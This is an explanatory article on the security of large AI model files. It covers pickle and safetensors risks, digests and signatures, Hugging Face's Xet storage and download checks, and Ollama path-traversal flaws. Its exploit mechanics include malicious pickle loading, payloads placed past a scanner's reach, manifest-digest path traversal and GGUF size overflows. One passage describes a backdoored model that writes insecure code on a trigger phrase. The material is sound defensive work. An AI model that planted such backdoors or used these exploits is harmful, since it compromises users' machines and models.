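# Security risks of very large model files: storage, transfer and integrity

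## What a model file is and what its size changes

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files, and almost every byte in them belongs to the weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. A program that runs the model combines its input with these numbers, layer after layer. An attacker can therefore change what the model does by altering the weights, or steal the model by copying them.

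Developers who release a model openly upload its files to a registry, a service that stores models and serves them for download. The best-known registry is Hugging Face's. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that it holds over 2.1 million models. An attacker may alter, replace or steal the files somewhere between the developer's machines and the processor that runs the model. Ordinary software faces the same dangers, but model files differ in size. Hugging Face's *Xet* describes files of gigabytes and up, a few of them terabytes, in binary formats that people cannot read. Some habits that protect ordinary software, such as checking every byte or having a colleague read the changes, become slow or impossible with such files.

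### Size and transfer time

The size of a model is close to a single product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB. Network speeds are measured in bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so 140 GB is 1,120 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer the file in 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, if nothing else is using it. The same calculation applies whether a customer is downloading the model or a thief is copying it out.

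Quantisation rewrites the weights with fewer bits each, which shrinks the file in proportion. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) dates the release of that Chinese lab's model to early November. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts at about 5.6 TB with 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB with 4 bits. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters and ships in a 4-bit format, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its size as 1.56 TB. Most of the extra 0.16 TB is probably the scale factors that such formats store with each small group of weights, plus some parts of the model stored at higher precision.

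| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 10 gigabits/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 5 min | 28 s |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 140 GB | 19 min | 2 min |
| Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 5.6 TB | 12 h 27 min | 75 min |

### The files in a repository

A model's page on a registry leads to a repository, which is a folder with a version history. Hugging Face lists 118 files in one copy of the Kimi K3 repository. Ninety-six of them are shards, or pieces of the weights, and most are about 17 GB. Software splits weights this way to keep each file manageable. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, starts a new shard at 50 GB by default, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. It also writes an index, a small text file that maps each parameter's name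 to the shard that holds it. The index needs the same protection as the shards, because editing it can make the loader read part of the model from a different file.

The remaining files are tiny by comparison. A configuration file gives the number of layers and similar settings. A tokenizer turns text into the numbered units that the model processes. A chat template arranges a conversation into the exact layout used in training, with markers for who is speaking.

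Some repositories also contain Python code, for models whose design Transformers does not yet support. The library runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The sample commands on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* include that option, so a user who pastes them in runs the repository's Python with their own permissions, even though the weights are in a format that cannot run code. For such models, Hugging Face's guide recommends pinning, which means requesting one exact revision by its commit identifier, so that the user does not receive later changes to the code without noticing. In the Kimi K3 copy, five of the Python files total about 62 kB, roughly one part in 25 million of the download.

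### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a leading library for training models, traditionally used it for weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these name a function and its arguments, and the loader imports and calls that function. In a normal file, the function rebuilds a tensor, which is a block of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command during loading, before anyone uses the model. Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source. It also notes that the loader ignores any bytes after the end of the object, so a file can carry extra material without causing an error. PyTorch now has a `weights_only` setting, which limits the loader to tensors and simple values. The user then has to obtain the code that defines the model separately,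 and that code can also be malicious.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first 8 bytes hold the length of a text header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The library rejects headers above 100 MB because they could exhaust memory. It also rejects files with gaps between tensors, which an attacker could use to build a file that is valid in two formats at once. It does not check the values of the weights.

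The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited the safetensors library and found, among other problems, that it lacked a check on tensor positions and that a tool for converting PyTorch files could run an attacker's code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* nevertheless reported no critical flaw leading to code execution. The converter's flaw presumably doesn't contradict this, because the converter has to open the old pickle file before it can write the new one. PyTorch's *Safetensors* now describes the format as unable to run code on loading.

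GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers, puts everything into one file. Under the specification from ggml, the project behind the format, the file starts with the letters GGUF, a version number and two counts. Settings follow as pairs of names and values, then a table giving the position of each tensor, then the weights. The settings include the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template, which NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* describes as a script in the templating language Jinja. The weights are plain data, like those in safetensors, but the software executes the template each time it formats a conversation. Someone who edits the template can therefore add an instruction to every prompt without changing the weights. If the program doesn't restrict what templates can call, the script may be able to do more than format text.

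A format's safety depends on how much it can express. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two libraries that save whole models as structured text instead of pickle and advertise this as safer. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted file run code when loaded. The text in those files specified which functions to call, and the libraries' checks on those functions were incomplete. Safetensors avoids this problem by storing only numbers.

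### Digests, hash trees and signatures

Software detects changes to a file with a cryptographic hash function, which takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. Changing any byte of the input changes the digest, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to build two inputs with the same digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is an email or a terabyte of data. For one 4.86 GB shard, Hugging Face shows the SHA-256 digest beside a 135-byte pointer file, which takes the shard's place in the version history.

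A single digest for a large file has a drawback: the recipient can check nothing until the last byte has arrived. A hash tree fixes this. Take a 140 GB file and cut it into four blocks of 35 GB, B1 to B4. With H as the hash function:

- hash each block: h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), h3 = H(B3), h4 = H(B4)
- hash the results in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)
- hash those two together: root = H(h12, h34)

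The root is the digest of the whole file. If an attacker changes one byte in B3, then h3, h34 and the root change, while h1, h2, h4 and h12 stay the same. A recipient who already has the true root can check B3 alone by hashing it, combining the result with h4, combining that with h12, and comparing the outcome with the root. This requires two extra digests, 64 bytes in all, and none of the other 105 GB.

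The saving grows with the number of blocks. Cutting the same file into 64 KB blocks, about the size that Hugging Face's Xet storage system uses, produces 2.1 million blocks. Checking any one of them takes at most 22 extra digests, or about 700 bytes.

A manifest extends this to a whole repository by listing every file with its digest. To sign it, the publisher computes a signature from the manifest and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this list. OpenSSF Model Signing is a standard for signing models this way. Signing takes almost no computation, since a manifest for 118 files is only a few kilobytes. Verification is still slow, because the recipient has to hash every file to check it against the list.

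The source of the digest matters as much as the comparison. If a registry supplies both the file and the digest, a match shows only that the file transferred correctly, because an intruder who controls the registry can replace both. A signature helps because the private key can be kept somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

### What a valid signature leaves open

These tools establish different properties, which people often confuse. Integrity means that the bytes received are the ones the publisher released, and a digest from a trusted source establishes it. Authenticity means that the named publisher did release them, and establishing it takes a signature and a reliable way of knowing whose key it is. Provenance is the record of what the model was made from and by which steps. GGUF has fields for provenance, such as the address of the parent model, but whoever writes the file fills them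 in, and the format does not verify them.

A model can pass all of these checks and still be harmful. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, then publish it under their own name, sign the manifest and describe the training data accurately. The digests would match, the signature would verify and the record would be true. Only tests of the model's behaviour could reveal the trick, and only if a tester happened to use the phrase or something close to it. Conversely, a harmless quantised copy fails an integrity check against the original, because quantisation changes nearly every byte.

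### From the developer's store to GPU memory

A model has usually passed through half a dozen copies before it runs in a company's data centre. The table follows one file and assumes that the developer signed a manifest before uploading and that the user checks it once, when the download finishes.

| Where the file is | Who could change it there | Does the check catch the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
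| Developer's own storage | Staff, or an intruder using their accounts | Only if the change came after signing |
| Registry | The registry's staff, an intruder, anyone with a stolen upload password or token | Yes |
| Delivery network or mirror | The operator of the servers that hold the extra copies | Yes |
| Local cache | Any user or program with permission to write to the folder | Only if the change came before the check |
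| Disk of the machine that runs the model | Its administrators, other software on it, an intruder | Only if the change came before the check |
| Main memory and GPU memory | The program running the model, the drivers, whoever controls the machine | No |

Because model files are so large, delivery networks store copies close to users. Hugging Face keeps copies of the Kimi K3 repository on servers in the United States and Europe, so that users on either continent do not have to download 1.56 TB from across the ocean. Third-party mirrors serve the same purpose, often without outside oversight. A signed manifest makes both fairly harmless, since it does not matter who delivered the files if the digests match.

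The interval between verifying a file and using it, which engineers call the check-to-use gap, can be long for large models. A team may download and verify a model in March, then load it from the same cache every day until autumn. The gap can also continue while the model is running. When a model does not fit into the memory of the GPU and the main processor, the Transformers library can keep the remaining weights in a folder on disk and read them again each time the model processes input. Anyone able to write to that folder could change the model between answers.

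### What size changes

Hashing a whole model file takes long enough that operators skip it. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second, a 140 GB model takes 2 minutes 20 seconds and Kimi K3 takes 26 minutes. Loading, however, has become much faster. Safetensors lets each GPU read only the tensors it needs, and Hugging Face reported that this cut the time to load the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model onto eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. BLOOM's weights take up about 350 GB at 2 bytes each, so hashing them at the assumed speed would take nearly eight times as long as loading them. An engineer who restarts a server ten times in an afternoon has an obvious reason to turn the check off, so some developers have moved the hashing onto the GPU.

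A download that takes three and a half hours can fail at many points, so download programs keep the partial file and request the rest from where it stopped. The finished file may then consist of pieces fetched from different servers on different days. If the publisher replaced the file in the meantime, or someone edited the partial copy, the result can have the right name and length but the wrong contents. Checking the digest of the finished file detects this even when the file size is correct.

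Few organisations want to store 1.56 TB on each of fifty machines, so they keep one copy of the model on a network drive that they all read. Anyone with permission to write to that drive can then change the model on all fifty machines.

Large files also make malware scanning harder. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues quote. A service with that workload has a strong incentive to read only the header and the beginning of a very large file, and an attacker who knows where the scanner stops can put the payload after that point.

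A small addition to a very large file is hard to notice from the file's size. A malicious program of 1 MB adds 0.006% to a 17 GB shard, and a folder listing that rounds to the nearest gigabyte shows "17 GB" with or without it. Checking the shard against a trusted digest would reveal the addition.

People cannot review a model's weights by reading them. When a programmer changes a line of source code, a colleague can compare the two versions and ask what the change is for. Further training may slightly alter billions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could judge. Reading a model of 70 billion parameters at one weight per second would take over 2,200 years. Comparing digests can show that two sets of weights differ, but not whether the difference is an improvement or a backdoor.

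Several of the best-known dangers have little to do with size. A pickle file can run a command whether it is a few hundred bytes or 100 GB. Python code in a repository, a stolen upload token, or a fake model with a name like a famous one can also do harm whatever the model's size. Scanners fail on small files too. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test attacks to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, two files in the Skops format received the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. One scanner recognised a malicious pickle file when its name ended in `.pkl` but reported the identical file as "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.skops`.

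## How Hugging Face stores and transfers large files: the Xet system

Hugging Face keeps models in repositories managed by Git, a version-control program that stores every past version of every file. Frank Denis (2026) explains in *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* why this suits source code better than model weights. Git can save space by storing related versions as differences, but for a large binary file the differences may be almost as big as the file.

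### Git LFS, the older method

Git Large File Storage (Git LFS) keeps large files in a separate store and puts a short text file, called a pointer file, in Git's history in place of each one. The pointer file contains the version of the LFS format and the large file's SHA-256 digest and length. Users download only the versions they check out.

The design is good for integrity because a user who pins a Git commit also pins the weights. The commit identifier covers the pointer, and the pointer contains a digest of the entire weights file. This only protects the user if some program hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with that digest.

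Git LFS tracks changes by whole file, so a developer who alters one byte of a 20 GB file uploads and stores another 20 GB. Hugging Face holds many versions and copies of similar models, and it built Xet to avoid paying to store the same bytes repeatedly. Repositories still contain LFS pointer files, but Xet stores the data they point to.

### How Xet cuts up a file

Hailey Johnson and Yucheng Low invented Xet at Hugging Face. Denis, an independent contributor, has since described its protocol in an Internet-Draft, which is a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. The June 2026 version gives the constants and algorithms in full.

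Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 KB. The obvious method would be to cut after every 64 KB exactly, but then inserting five bytes near the start would shift every later boundary and make every later chunk look new. Xet uses content-defined chunking, in which the data itself determines where the cuts fall. The program reads the file byte by byte and keeps a running 64-bit number h, called a rolling hash. For each byte b, it looks up a constant T[b] in a public table of 256 constants and computes:

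h = (2h + T[b]) mod 2^64

The chunk ends when the top 16 bits of h are all zero, which happens about once in 65,536 bytes of random data. Each doubling shifts the contribution of earlier bytes one bit to the left, so a byte stops affecting h after 64 more bytes. Where a chunk ends therefore depends mostly on the 64 bytes before that point, and the same stretch of weights tends to produce the same chunks wherever it appears.

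Xet also keeps chunks between 8 KiB and 128 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), though the last chunk of a file can be smaller. With those limits, chunks of random data should average about 62 KiB, and roughly 15% of them should reach the maximum.

The client then hashes each chunk to a 32-byte digest with BLAKE3, a fast cryptographic hash function. The rolling hash only sets the chunk boundaries and offers no protection, since anyone can construct data that produces a chosen value of h.

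Xet groups new chunks into blocks, called xorbs, of at most 64 MiB or 8,192 chunks. Denis points out that without this grouping, a 1 GB file would need 16,000 separate requests. Xet uses content addressing, meaning it names stored data by its digest. A block's name is the root of a hash tree over its chunks.

Xet computes the file's digest from a similar tree over all its chunks. The tree joins up to nine digests at a time, rather than two as in a binary tree, and each step also hashes the sizes of the pieces. Xet uses one fixed key to hash chunks and another to combine digests, so that nobody can pass off the input of one operation as the input of the other. These keys are public constants, so a correct digest is not evidence of who computed it.

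Finally, the server stores a recipe for rebuilding the file. Each entry identifies a block and a run of chunks within that block.

### A 20 GB file before and after an edit

Hugging Face's *Deduplication* gives the example of a 20 GB file, which has 312,500 chunks if each is 64,000 bytes. The chunk digests take up 10 MB at 32 bytes each, and the chunks fill about 300 blocks.

If a developer inserts 100 bytes in the middle of a 20 GB file, the chunk containing the insertion changes, and sometimes the next one does too, before the chunk boundaries line up again. The client uploads about 64 KB of new data and a new recipe. The recipe has about 300 entries of 96 bytes each, including verification digests, so it takes about 29 KB and the whole upload is around 0.1 MB. Fixed 64 KB chunks would require uploading everything after the insertion, about 10 GB, and Git LFS would require uploading all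 20 GB. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the Git LFS upload takes 160 seconds and the Xet upload about a thousandth of a second.

The client still has to read and hash all 20 GB on the developer's disk to find what changed. The saving also depends on the kind of edit. If a developer retrains only a few layers, most chunks stay the same. Training the whole model further, or quantising it, changes nearly every chunk, so Xet uploads about as much as Git LFS would.

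### What the client checks during a download

Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. The client sends the file's Xet digest to the server, along with an access token.
2. The server returns the recipe and a set of signed web addresses. Each address authorises only the byte ranges listed in it, and it expires soon afterwards.
3. The client fetches those ranges and decompresses the chunks.
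4. For each entry in the recipe, the client adds up the decompressed lengths and rejects the download if the total is wrong.
5. The client joins the chunks in order and writes the file.

The only mandatory check on the result is the length in step 4. The client knows the file's digest from the start, so it could do a much stronger check by hashing the chunks, rebuilding the tree and comparing the root. Denis's draft recommends that clients verify digests when possible but does not require it. The draft does require clients to reject any chunk whose header declares more than 128 KiB of decompressed data. This stops a tiny malicious chunk from expanding until it fills the machine's memory, but it does not detect wrong weights of the right size.

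The download function in *hf-xet 1.5.0*, Hugging Face's client library, waits for the transfers to finish and returns the file paths without comparing digests itself. Hugging Face's *xet-data 1.5.2* includes a function that recomputes the Xet digest of a file on disk. Comments in the code list verifying downloads as one of its uses, but other software has to call it. The client may do more than these two functions show, since lower-level code may also check chunks as they arrive, and PyPI's *hf xet* page already lists version 1.8.0. The documented procedure doesn't require any further checks, so users can't count on them.

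Most people download models through a Python library called `huggingface_hub`, which can also fetch files by ordinary HTTP. In the older version shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the library checks the file's length after an HTTP download and shows an error beginning "Consistency check failed" if it differs from the expected length. The current version makes the same comparison, and neither version's HTTP download function compares digests.

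The library names each large cached file after its SHA-256 digest, which it takes from the server's reply before the download begins. Someone who sees this 64-character name in the cache folder may reasonably but wrongly assume that a program computed it from the downloaded contents.

### Resuming a download and reading the cache

When the HTTP downloader resumes an interrupted transfer, it does not check the bytes already on disk. The older version returns immediately if the partial file has the expected length. Hugging Face's delivery network stores files under their digests, so the remaining bytes are unlikely to come from a newer version of the model. The bytes already downloaded may still have changed on the user's disk.

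Resuming a download can also go wrong without an attacker. A server may ignore the request to start partway through and send the whole file again. If a 10 GB download stopped at 4 GB and the client appended the full file, the result would be 14 GB long, which the length check would catch. The current client also detects this kind of reply and clears the partial file before continuing.

Hugging Face's *Understand caching* describes two caches on the user's disk, one for whole files and one for chunks. If a user pins an exact commit and the file is already in the cache, the older code returns the file's path without contacting the server or reading the contents. It also uses a cached copy when it cannot reach the server. Pinning therefore protects against later changes at the registry, but not against changes to the local copy.

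The chunk cache could spread an error further. If a cached chunk is damaged and the client does not hash it again before use, the client would insert the same damage into every later file that shares the chunk. Denis's draft allows clients to keep cached chunks indefinitely because the content belonging to a digest never changes, but a failing disk or another user can still change the cached copy.

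### Accidental corruption and the limits of a length check

Hugging Face suggests that clients write several parts of a file at once if the disk is suited to it. If the program crashes after writing the last part but before filling in an earlier one, the file may have its full length but contain only zeros where the earlier part should be.

Memory and disks can also flip single bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%, which would probably have no visible effect. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to about 3.4 × 10^36, which could ruin the model's output. Neither flip changes the file's length. If Xet has compressed the damaged chunk, decompression may fail and expose the error, but Xet leaves data uncompressed if it doesn't compress well, and damage to that data wouldn't cause this failure.

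The registry's own copy may also be faulty. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model download freezing at exact percentage*, a user reported that the download of a large file stalled at the same point on a rented Linux machine and on a Mac, without an error message. The user asked whether the stored object or its recipe was corrupt and how to tell.

| What went wrong | Length check | Digest comparison |
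| --- | --- | --- |
| The download stopped early | Detects it | Detects it |
| The client appended a full copy to a partial one | Detects it | Detects it |
| An earlier part of the file contains only zeros | Misses it | Detects it |
| A bit flipped on the user's disk | Misses it | Detects it, if done afterwards |
| Someone edited the cached weights in place | Misses it | Detects it, if done afterwards |
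| A delivery server supplied altered weights of the same length | Misses it | Detects it, if the digest came from elsewhere |
| The publisher uploaded a file that was already damaged | Misses it | Misses it |

### The command for verifying a cache

Users can check their local files against the registry themselves with the command `hf cache verify` (Hugging Face, 2025). It lists the files of a revision on the registry, matches them with the local copies, then computes a checksum for each local file and compares it with the registry's. Users can choose a particular revision or check an ordinary folder outside the cache.

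The command reports mismatched checksums as a failure. By default, it only warns about missing or extra files, unless users add `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files` to turn those warnings into errors. The second flag matters for repositories with Python code, because an extra file may be a script that someone planted.

Such a check would find most of the faults in the table, including edits to the cache. But users have to remember to run it and wait while it reads every byte, and it would miss any changes made between the check and the file's use.

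Fewer SHA-256 digests may be available in the future. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, the Xet client no longer computes SHA-256 for files uploaded to buckets, which are storage areas separate from the model repositories. Hugging Face made the change to speed up large uploads. These files still have a Xet digest, but anyone who wants to check a file with a standard SHA-256 tool must get the expected digest from the uploader.

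### HTTPS, delivery networks and mirrors

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a client and a server, detects changes to the data in transit, and uses a certificate to confirm the server's domain name. It protects a download from the operator of a café's wireless network or an internet provider along the route.

HTTPS protects one connection at a time. A file from Hugging Face may have been on a delivery server's disk for days before a user downloads it. If someone alters the file there, or a faulty disk damages it, HTTPS does not detect the change.

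A digest comparison is especially useful here because the client gets the digest from Hugging Face's main service and the bytes from the delivery network. An intruder who controls only the delivery server therefore cannot change both. Checking only the length does not provide this protection. The comparison requires no extra download, only time to hash the data.

The digest may not protect users who download from an independent mirror. Users can change the `endpoint` setting in `huggingface_hub` to download from another address when Hugging Face's main site is slow or blocked. The mirror then supplies the file's length and digest as well as the file, so a dishonest operator can alter the file and provide a length and digest that match. Running `hf cache verify` with the same setting doesn't detect this, because it gets the digests from the mirror again. Running it against Hugging Face directly,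 or comparing the files with digests obtained from there, avoids the problem. A company proxy that decrypts HTTPS traffic for inspection can alter the file, length and digest in much the same way.

The signed addresses create a smaller risk to confidentiality. Each address contains its own authorisation, so anyone who obtains one, for instance from a proxy's logs, can fetch the listed byte ranges until the address expires.

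### What sharing chunks can reveal

Xet saves space by keeping one copy of a chunk for many repositories. Denis's draft allows this even when one repository is public and another is gated (users must accept terms or request access first).

To avoid unnecessary uploads, the client checks whether a chunk has already appeared in the session or in a local record of earlier uploads. It can also ask the server whether anyone has stored the chunk. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* limits these queries to the first chunk of each file and to chunks whose digests match a pattern, which about one in 1,024 do. In the 20 GB file, about 305 chunks match the pattern.

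The server returns the code 200 if the chunk exists and 404 if it doesn't. Denis acknowledges this as a leak, although the code does not reveal which repository contains the chunk. The leak seems fairly minor for model weights, because nobody can guess 64 KB of trained weights, so only someone who already has the file can ask about it. That person might still learn, for example, that somebody has uploaded a model that was supposed to be secret.

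Small files with predictable contents are more exposed. A text file under 8 KiB is a single chunk, which always qualifies for a query because it is the first in its file. If an attacker knows everything in a private settings file except a four-digit code, they can build all 10,000 versions, hash each one and query the server until it returns HTTP 200. Query limits would slow this down.

After a match, the server also returns a list of other chunks stored nearby, so that the client can find further matches without querying the server again. In this list, the server replaces each chunk's digest with an HMAC of that digest, which is a hash computed with a key, and it includes the key with the list. A client that has a chunk can compute the HMAC of its digest with the same key and look for the result in the list, but it cannot work backwards from the list to the digests of chunks it doesn't have.

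This protects chunks only if their contents are hard to guess. Anyone who has received a list also has the key, so they can test guesses against the list on their own computer, where the server's query limits don't apply. Hugging Face changes the key periodically, which makes lists from different times harder to compare. Denis also allows operators to leave very sensitive chunks out of the shared index, which is a more reliable defence.

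### Whether a digest is enough to obtain the data

Knowing a file's digest should not be enough to download it, so the draft requires the server to confirm that the user has permission to read the file before issuing any signed URLs.

An attacker might try to get around this by pretending to upload the file. They would register a new file in their own repository, with a recipe that refers to blocks already in storage, and then download it as its owner. To prevent this, Xet requires the client to send a verification digest for each entry in the recipe. Denis describes these digests as proof that the uploader has the actual data.

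The formula in the draft appears to prove only that the client knows the chunks' digests. It takes the list of digests as input and uses a key that is public, so an attacker who had the plain digests but none of the data could compute the right answer. The protection depends on keeping those digests secret, which is presumably why the server never sends them out in plain form. Hugging Face's servers may also make checks that the draft does not describe. Even so, an organisation with a private model would be wise to treat its chunk digests as confidential, including any copies in logs or in the client's records of past uploads.

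The same block can be part of both a public file and a gated one, so a delivery network whose cache ignored the signature in an address could give a gated block to someone without permission. The draft requires operators either to keep a separate cache entry for each signed address or to check authorisation on every request.

### Attacks on the chunking itself

Since the table and the cutting rule are public, an attacker can choose where the cuts fall. By placing a suitable 64-byte pattern every 8 KiB, they could split a 20 GB file into 2.4 million chunks with 78 MB of digests, eight times the normal amount. The minimum chunk size prevents a larger increase, and Denis recommends limits on requests and on the size of uploaded records. The attack wastes the server's resources but does not help anyone replace a chunk, which would require breaking BLAKE3.

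In encrypted backup services, where the provider is not supposed to know what customers store, content-defined chunking can reveal which files they have. The sequence of chunk lengths can identify a known file even when its contents are encrypted, so some backup programs keep their chunking rule secret, and attackers try to recover it. There is little point in attacking Xet this way, because its rule is already public and Hugging Face's servers can read the chunks anyway.

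### A digest from the same server

The expected length, the SHA-256 digest, the Xet digest and the recipe all come from Hugging Face, so an intruder with full control of its servers could replace them along with the model. The altered file would pass a full check of the hash tree, and `hf cache verify` would report success.

A user who pins a commit still has to trust the server to return the right revision. In principle, the commit identifier covers the pointer file and therefore the weights, but the download code takes the digest for that commit from the server's reply and does not recompute the commit identifier from the repository's contents.

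The user therefore needs a digest from another source, such as a record they made before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face or a manifest the developer signed under OpenSSF Model Signing.

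## Ollama: when a registry attacks the program that downloads from it

A dishonest registry can use a digest to make an altered file look genuine. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a registry could also use the digest field to write files onto the computer downloading a model. The flaw was in Ollama, an open-source program for running language models on one's own machines. By May 2026, Ollama had more than 171,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026).

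### How Ollama fetches a model

Ollama consists of a server, which stores and runs the models, and a client, which sends the server requests. Both often run on the same computer. Wiz's *Probllama* explains how the server handles a request to pull (download) a model:

1. It fetches the model's manifest from a registry. The manifest lists the model's layers, which are separate files for the weights, the chat template, the licence and so on, with the type, digest and size of each.
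2. It downloads the layers.
3. It saves each layer in a folder named `blobs`. The file name is `sha256-` followed by the 64 hexadecimal digits of the layer's digest.
4. It saves the manifest in another folder, which registers the model with the server.

This is content addressing, in a format that Ollama took from Docker, a system for packaging and running software.

The server uses Ollama's own registry by default, but a request can specify a different one. This is useful for companies with private models. However, anyone can set up a registry, so the server may download from one run by an attacker.

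### The 2024 flaw

The server chose where to save a layer by joining the path of the `blobs` folder to the text in the manifest's digest field. A real digest always gives a path inside that folder. But before version 0.1.34, the server did not check that the text looked like a digest, so a registry could put part of a file path there instead. In a path, `../` means the folder one level up, so joining `/models/blobs/` and `../../notes.txt` gives `/notes.txt`, which is outside the model store. Programmers call this path traversal, an old and familiar error in web software.

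Comparing the layer with its digest would have come too late, because the server would already have written the file. A program can hash a small download in memory before saving it, but it usually has to write a 40 GB layer to disk as the data arrives, so it needs a path before it can check whether the contents match the digest.

An attacker who can replace a system setting or a program's library may get their own code to run the next time a program starts, because these files determine which code the computer loads. In Ollama's Docker image, the server could change such files because it ran as root, the Linux account with full control of the system.

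The Docker image also accepted connections from other machines, and Ollama had no built-in login. An attacker who could reach such a server could tell it to pull a model from their own registry, without having to persuade anyone to download a bad model. The default Linux installation accepted requests only from the same computer, which made a remote attack much harder.

The same mistake let attackers read files. When the server pushed (uploaded) a model to a registry, it used the digest field to find each layer on disk. If an attacker had planted a manifest with a path in that field, the server sent the file at that path.

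Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024. Ollama's developers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it in version 0.1.34 three days later. When Wiz published its account on 24 June, many servers open to the internet were still running older versions.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-37032 in the CVE catalogue, the public list of software flaws. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032*, the old code failed to enforce the rule that a SHA-256 digest must have exactly 64 hexadecimal digits. The code mishandled text that had too few digits, had too many, or began with `../`.

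A hostile registry can put anything in a manifest, so the program has to treat every field as untrusted input, including the digests it later uses to check the files.

### The same error in later code

The error reappeared two years later. NVD's *CVE-2026-7020 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes path traversal through the digest in `digestToPath`, a function in Ollama's newer code for transferring tensors. The flaw affects versions up to 0.20.2, and NVD rates the attack as difficult. GitLab's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026), dated 26 April, adds that an exploit is public and that Ollama's developers did not respond to the report.

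Torres (2026), in *Ollama Ollama*, relays another record, CVE-2026-103663, about a function of the same name. An ordinary request to pull a model could make the server write a layer outside the model store. In most of Ollama's Docker images, that could again lead to an attacker's code running as root. Version 0.35.0 fixes the flaw. The security company VulnCheck lists it as already exploited, based on public reports.

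It is unclear whether the second record describes a new route to the same weakness or a case that an earlier repair missed. Either way, the developers had known the right check since May 2024 but had not applied it everywhere that Ollama turns a digest into a path.

Ollama's updater for Windows had a similar fault. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, reported that the updater built file paths from headers in the update server's reply without checking them. Its signature check also returned success for every file.

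### Registries that attackers set up

*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a scan that the security company Rapid7 ran on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 Ollama servers open to the internet and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). It found models pulled from a bare IP address on the lists of 1,817 servers, and models from free tunnels or throwaway registries on the lists of 1,721. A server can appear in both counts.

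Even if the model is harmless, an attacker who runs the registry sees the request from such a pull arrive and learns that the server accepts commands from strangers and can open outgoing connections. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes a campaign that used crafted registry addresses to identify such servers.

Rapid7 found entries on 55 servers with encoded file paths pointing to password files, cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles the one used to exploit the 2024 flaw. Rapid7 does not know which versions the servers were running, so the entries are evidence that attackers tried to obtain these files, but the attempts may all have failed.

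Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives 12,000 for February, while The Hacker News reports that a flaw disclosed in May could affect over 300,000. Some of the servers LeakIX found held privately trained models. An attacker can steal these models by asking the server to push them to another registry, without exploiting any flaw.

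### False sizes in a GGUF header

A registry can also attack through the contents of a layer. A program reading a GGUF file uses the tensor counts, dimensions and positions in the file's header to reserve memory and decide how much data to copy. If these numbers are false and the program does not check them, it may read or write memory that it uses for something else.

One common cause is integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around past zero. Suppose a reader uses 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535. A file declares a tensor with 150 rows, 220 columns and 2 bytes per weight:

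- true size: 150 × 220 × 2 = 66,000 bytes
- size after wrapping: 66,000 − 65,536 = 464 bytes

The reader reserves 464 bytes. If it copies the tensor row by row, it writes all 66,000 bytes, and the last 65,536 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program may crash, or, if the attacker has chosen the data carefully, the overwritten memory may change which code runs next.

In practice, programs that read model files mostly use 64-bit numbers for sizes, which wrap around to zero at about 18.4 million terabytes. That is over three million times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits per parameter. No legitimate model comes near the limit, so ordinary testing does not expose the error. An attacker can trigger it with a small file, because only the dimensions declared in the header need to be huge.

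Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes this same problem in llama.cpp, a popular C and C++ program for running GGUF models. For a tensor with certain dimensions, the function that calculates its size could return 4 MB instead of exabytes (millions of terabytes).

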